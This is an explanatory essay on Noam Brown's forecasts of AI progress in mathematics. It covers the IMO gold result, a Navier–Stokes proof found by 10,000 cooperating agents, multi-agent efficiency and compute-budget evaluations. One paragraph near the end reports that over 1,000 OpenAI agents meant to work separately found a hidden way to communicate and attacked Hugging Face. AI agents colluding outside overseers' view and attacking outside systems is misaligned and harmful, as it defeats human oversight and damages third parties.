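In July 2025, a month after Brown told Latent Space that progress was on track, an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The Olympiad requires full written proofs, which a computer can't grade by comparing numbers. Brown appeared in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* with Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu, the other members of the core team. They had hired former medallists as graders, and the three who read each proof agreed on whether it was correct. On the sixth and hardest problem, the model used a lot of computation and then replied that it had no answer.

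Brown gave most of the credit to Wei, whose technique had met a decent amount of scepticism inside OpenAI. Wei said it had shown early promise on tasks where success is hard to verify. This partly answers researchers who had doubted that reasoning models would work without known answers to check against, although a proof, unlike a business plan, is still either right or wrong.

This time Brown had been more optimistic than his colleagues. When Wei joined OpenAI, Brown asked when a model would win Olympiad gold, and Wei thought a win in 2025 was very unlikely. About two months before the contest, Brown offered to bet another researcher that the team would get gold. The researcher put the chance below one in three but didn't want to bet against colleagues.

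### Tenfold a year

Brown later described progress in mathematics by how long a skilled person needs for the problems that models can solve. In *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员：除了自我进化，更可怕的是AI正学会“隐藏自己*, a Chinese summary of Brown's September 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, 许 lists four steps: about 5 seconds for grade-school problems, about 1 minute for a harder test called MATH, about 10 minutes for AIME problems and about 100 minutes for Olympiad problems. Brown put the growth at roughly tenfold a year and had therefore expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem around 2028. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000.

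Starting from the Olympiad, the trend is

human time in year y ≈ 100 minutes × 10^(y − 2025),

which gives about 17 hours in 2026, 170 hours in 2027 and 1,700 hours in 2028. In the 2025 interview, Wei estimated that a research problem takes a mathematician about 1,500 hours. By 2028, then, models would be solving problems that occupy one researcher for most of a year.

Millennium problems are much harder than that by the same measure. Wei called them "still very far away" because whole fields had spent lifetimes on them. A 40-year career at 2,000 hours a year comes to 80,000 hours, which the trend reaches in early 2030. A hundred such careers come to 8 million hours, which it reaches in 2032. Taken literally, the trend points to a later date than the one Brown drew from it.

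But the growth rate is uncertain. Going from 5 seconds to 100 minutes is a 1,200-fold increase, which takes just over three years at tenfold a year. Wei said people were still working on grade-school problems about two years before the Olympiad result. If the whole increase took two years, the rate was about 35-fold a year, and the trend would reach a career's work in mid-2028. Because the four points are only loosely dated, they can support Brown's expectation or put it two years too early. Total human effort is also a doubtful measure of an unsolved problem, because it includes people repeating each other's failures.

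### Navier–Stokes

AI solved its first Millennium problem in September 2026, at least 16 months ahead of Brown's date. The problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shown it sometimes can. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI had used a model it had not yet released, which needed 88 hours.

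A Chinese account based on OpenAI's announcement, 新智元's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026), describes the work. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August. On 1 September, the company heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems and set groups of agents (copies of the model that can run code and use tools) to work on all the unsolved ones. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. OpenAI then moved the agents working on other Millennium problems to the related Navier–Stokes problem and gave them the Euler solution as a starting point.

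By the end, about 10,000 agents were working at once. They sent each other 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. They found that a fluid starting at rest, pushed by a smooth outside force, can blow up. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI is in dispute over credit with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had also been working on the equations, according to Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*.

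Sam Altman put the cost at around $10 million. When Brown argued in 2024 that the ceiling was high, he cited costs from a cent per query to $1 million for an important answer. Within two years, his own company had spent about ten times the upper figure on one problem.

The result also shows why the trend was a poor guide. The trend tracks the kind of problem that models solve routinely, which fourteen months after the Olympiad would be problems that take a skilled person about a day. OpenAI, however, tried several Millennium problems and then concentrated on the most promising. The first success in such a group will come earlier than success on a typical problem in it.

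Brown told Patel that even he had expected the result to take longer. Two weeks before it, he had made a bet with a researcher at a leading laboratory who thought a solution would not come until after 2027. According to 新智元's dates, the bet came about a week before OpenAI began training the model that found the proof. Brown also described someone who had worked on Navier–Stokes and had once felt able to predict AI progress 12 months ahead, but now felt confident only about the next three.

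His older guess on No Priors, that a model with truly general reasoning might prove the Riemann hypothesis within five years, did better. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Alpöge proved it on 20 November 2026, working with Anthropic's internal Claude models. A mathematician took part, so this isn't quite the unaided proof Brown had imagined, but it came within his five years. Those five years ran to about 2028, the same year he later gave for a Millennium problem. By the time of that later forecast, he expected such a result rather than just thinking it possible, but he had barely changed the date.

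### What 10,000 agents add

Brown thought the main reason for the success was a very strong general model that could work for a long time. He said he wouldn't assign even 10% of the credit to the multi-agent system, though the number of agents had attracted much of the attention (translated by 林, 2026, in *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%*).

In the English transcript, *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), Brown explains that the agents are used because several working side by side finish sooner than one, just as a team does. This is less efficient, because no single agent has all the context. One may repeat work that another has finished, or use tokens explaining a result that a lone agent would already have in front of it.

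OpenAI had measured this only on a small scale. Four agents finished some tests twice as fast as one, but since each worked for half as long, the total cost doubled. Sixteen agents followed a similar pattern but were slightly less efficient. Brown said that mathematics divides fairly well among agents and web research extremely well. He suspected that writing a novel, the subject of his 2017 forecast, hardly divides at all.

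These figures allow only a very rough estimate of how long a single agent would have needed for Navier–Stokes. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours comes to 880,000 agent-hours, so one agent doing all the same work would need about 100 years. If every fourfold increase in agents doubles the speed, 10,000 agents are 100 times faster than one, and a single agent would have needed about a year. It's also possible that a third of the work can't be divided. Four agents would then still be twice as fast as one, but no number of agents could be more than three times as fast. The results for 16 agents seem to fit the first pattern better, but nobody has tested either at 10,000. Brown said a proper comparison at that scale would cost too much and that OpenAI hadn't tried the problem with a single agent.

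His 10% is therefore a judgement rather than a measurement. It gained some support in October, when OpenAI released results on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimated that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computation, far too little for a swarm of 10,000 agents. It judged at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. A strong model can evidently do a lot without a swarm. But if one agent would have needed a year on Navier–Stokes, the swarm accounts for nearly all of the speed that made Brown's date wrong.

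The agents' teamwork was also less scripted than in most such systems, where a coordinating agent hands out tasks and the others report only to it. OpenAI let any agent insert a message into another's working text and left them to organise themselves. According to *OpenAI推理之父最新访谈！数学只是多智能体时代的开胃菜* (程, 2026), Brown recalled two agents that had reached different answers. They went through each other's reasoning until one conceded and told the rest it was changing its answer.

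In the same interview, Brown said progress in mathematics might slow down because problems hard enough to teach models anything become scarce as the models improve. A language model learns from problems that people set it, and it learns nothing from one it can solve in a second. Go programs had self-play, which always supplies an opponent of equal strength and helped them go from beating the European champion to playing far better than any human within about a year. He thought there were ways around the shortage of problems and that OpenAI had not yet hit the limit.

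### One score for many budgets

In a June 2026 essay, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown argued that a model that can use $10 million of computation on one problem is hard to describe with a single test score. He had given a talk in April, *The Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (Brown, 2026), at a workshop on science and society after AGI. His main point, according to the abstract of a later conference talk with the same title as the essay, was that single-number benchmarks hide trends in both capability and safety. He wanted developers to publish performance at a range of computing budgets instead.

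Suppose two models both score 40% at a cent per question. One gains 5 points from every tenfold increase in spending and the other gains 15, so at a dollar per question they score 50% and 70%. Anyone who tests them only at a cent will call them equal and, if the second model is newer, conclude that there has been no progress.

This matters for safety because companies use such tests to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. In a June interview summarised by Web Directions, Brown pointed out that companies' policies for these decisions often don't specify how much computation a test should allow. As an example of an ability that people could overlook, he said that GPT-5.5, with enough computation and scaffolding, could disprove a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Allowing more computation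 also makes a test slower. He told Patel that new models come out about every two months, so a laboratory could not finish testing a model on a three-month task before releasing it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried much larger budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five sets of tasks. When a model's working text grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary so that the model could continue. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers in each attempt. In half of the attempts, it learned whether each answer was right.

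The table compares the largest budget commonly used in published tests with the largest the researchers tried. The last column shows the average gain for each tenfold increase in budget between the two.

| Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
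| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small, but so was the increase in its budget, and all six models were still improving at the limit. HealthBench is the clear exception to Brown's argument, since using over 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing. The mathematics result is the least certain, because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely.

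The scoring was also generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right. The model might have no way of knowing which one, so a user would have to pick out the right answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most of the tests, but the effects of serial and parallel computation stayed the same. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25 points when models learned whether they were right and 9 when they did not. Brown had long described this advantage of having a checker.

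The Institute found larger effects in computer security. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of task, in a skilled person's time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14 for the best models. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model could finish a simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with less than 30 million tokens.

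Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens, so the larger budget made progress over the past year look about 60% faster. AISI had earlier estimated, using the small budget, that task length doubled every 4.7 months. A rate 60% faster would mean doubling about every 2.9 months. Brown's figure of tenfold a year, which means doubling every 3.6 months, falls between the two. The tasks are different, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Even so, a forecaster who relied on small-budget tests would have underestimated the rate of progress.

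People also underestimate models for reasons other than budgets. In July 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately found a way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brown told Patel that most measures of the model's behaviour had looked good beforehand, but that the team had underestimated how serious the few exceptions were. He concluded that people had underestimated the AI and should never do so again.

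### AI research on AI

If AI can do AI research, it may speed up its own development, and Brown's dates could prove too late again. He thought the progress in mathematics made this possibility worth taking seriously, but he didn't expect research to become 100 times faster overnight. Mathematics depends almost entirely on thinking, while AI research also needs experiments. Many of these have to run in sequence, so AI research faces the waiting-time limit he had described in 2025.

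According to 许, Brown said that a threefold speed-up would already be enormous, given how fast the field was moving, and that he couldn't rule out 50% or tenfold. A standard formula shows what separates these figures. If a share s of research time goes on experiments that AI can't shorten, and AI makes everything else k times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

However large k becomes, the gain can't exceed 1/s, where s is the share of the time that can't be reduced. The limit is a 50% gain if that share is two thirds, a threefold gain if it is a third, and a tenfold gain if it is a tenth. A hundredfold gain would be possible only if experiments took up no more than 1% of the time.

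The weak point is the assumption that s stays fixed. A better researcher may need fewer experiments, or may learn as much from smaller ones. Brown accepted something close to this when Patel asked how OpenAI would fare with a hundredth of its computing power but the smartest people in the world. He said progress would be noticeably slower, but not 100 times slower. He also noted that AI only has to be good at building a better learner, not at everything, to speed up its own development, and that success at this is easy to measure.
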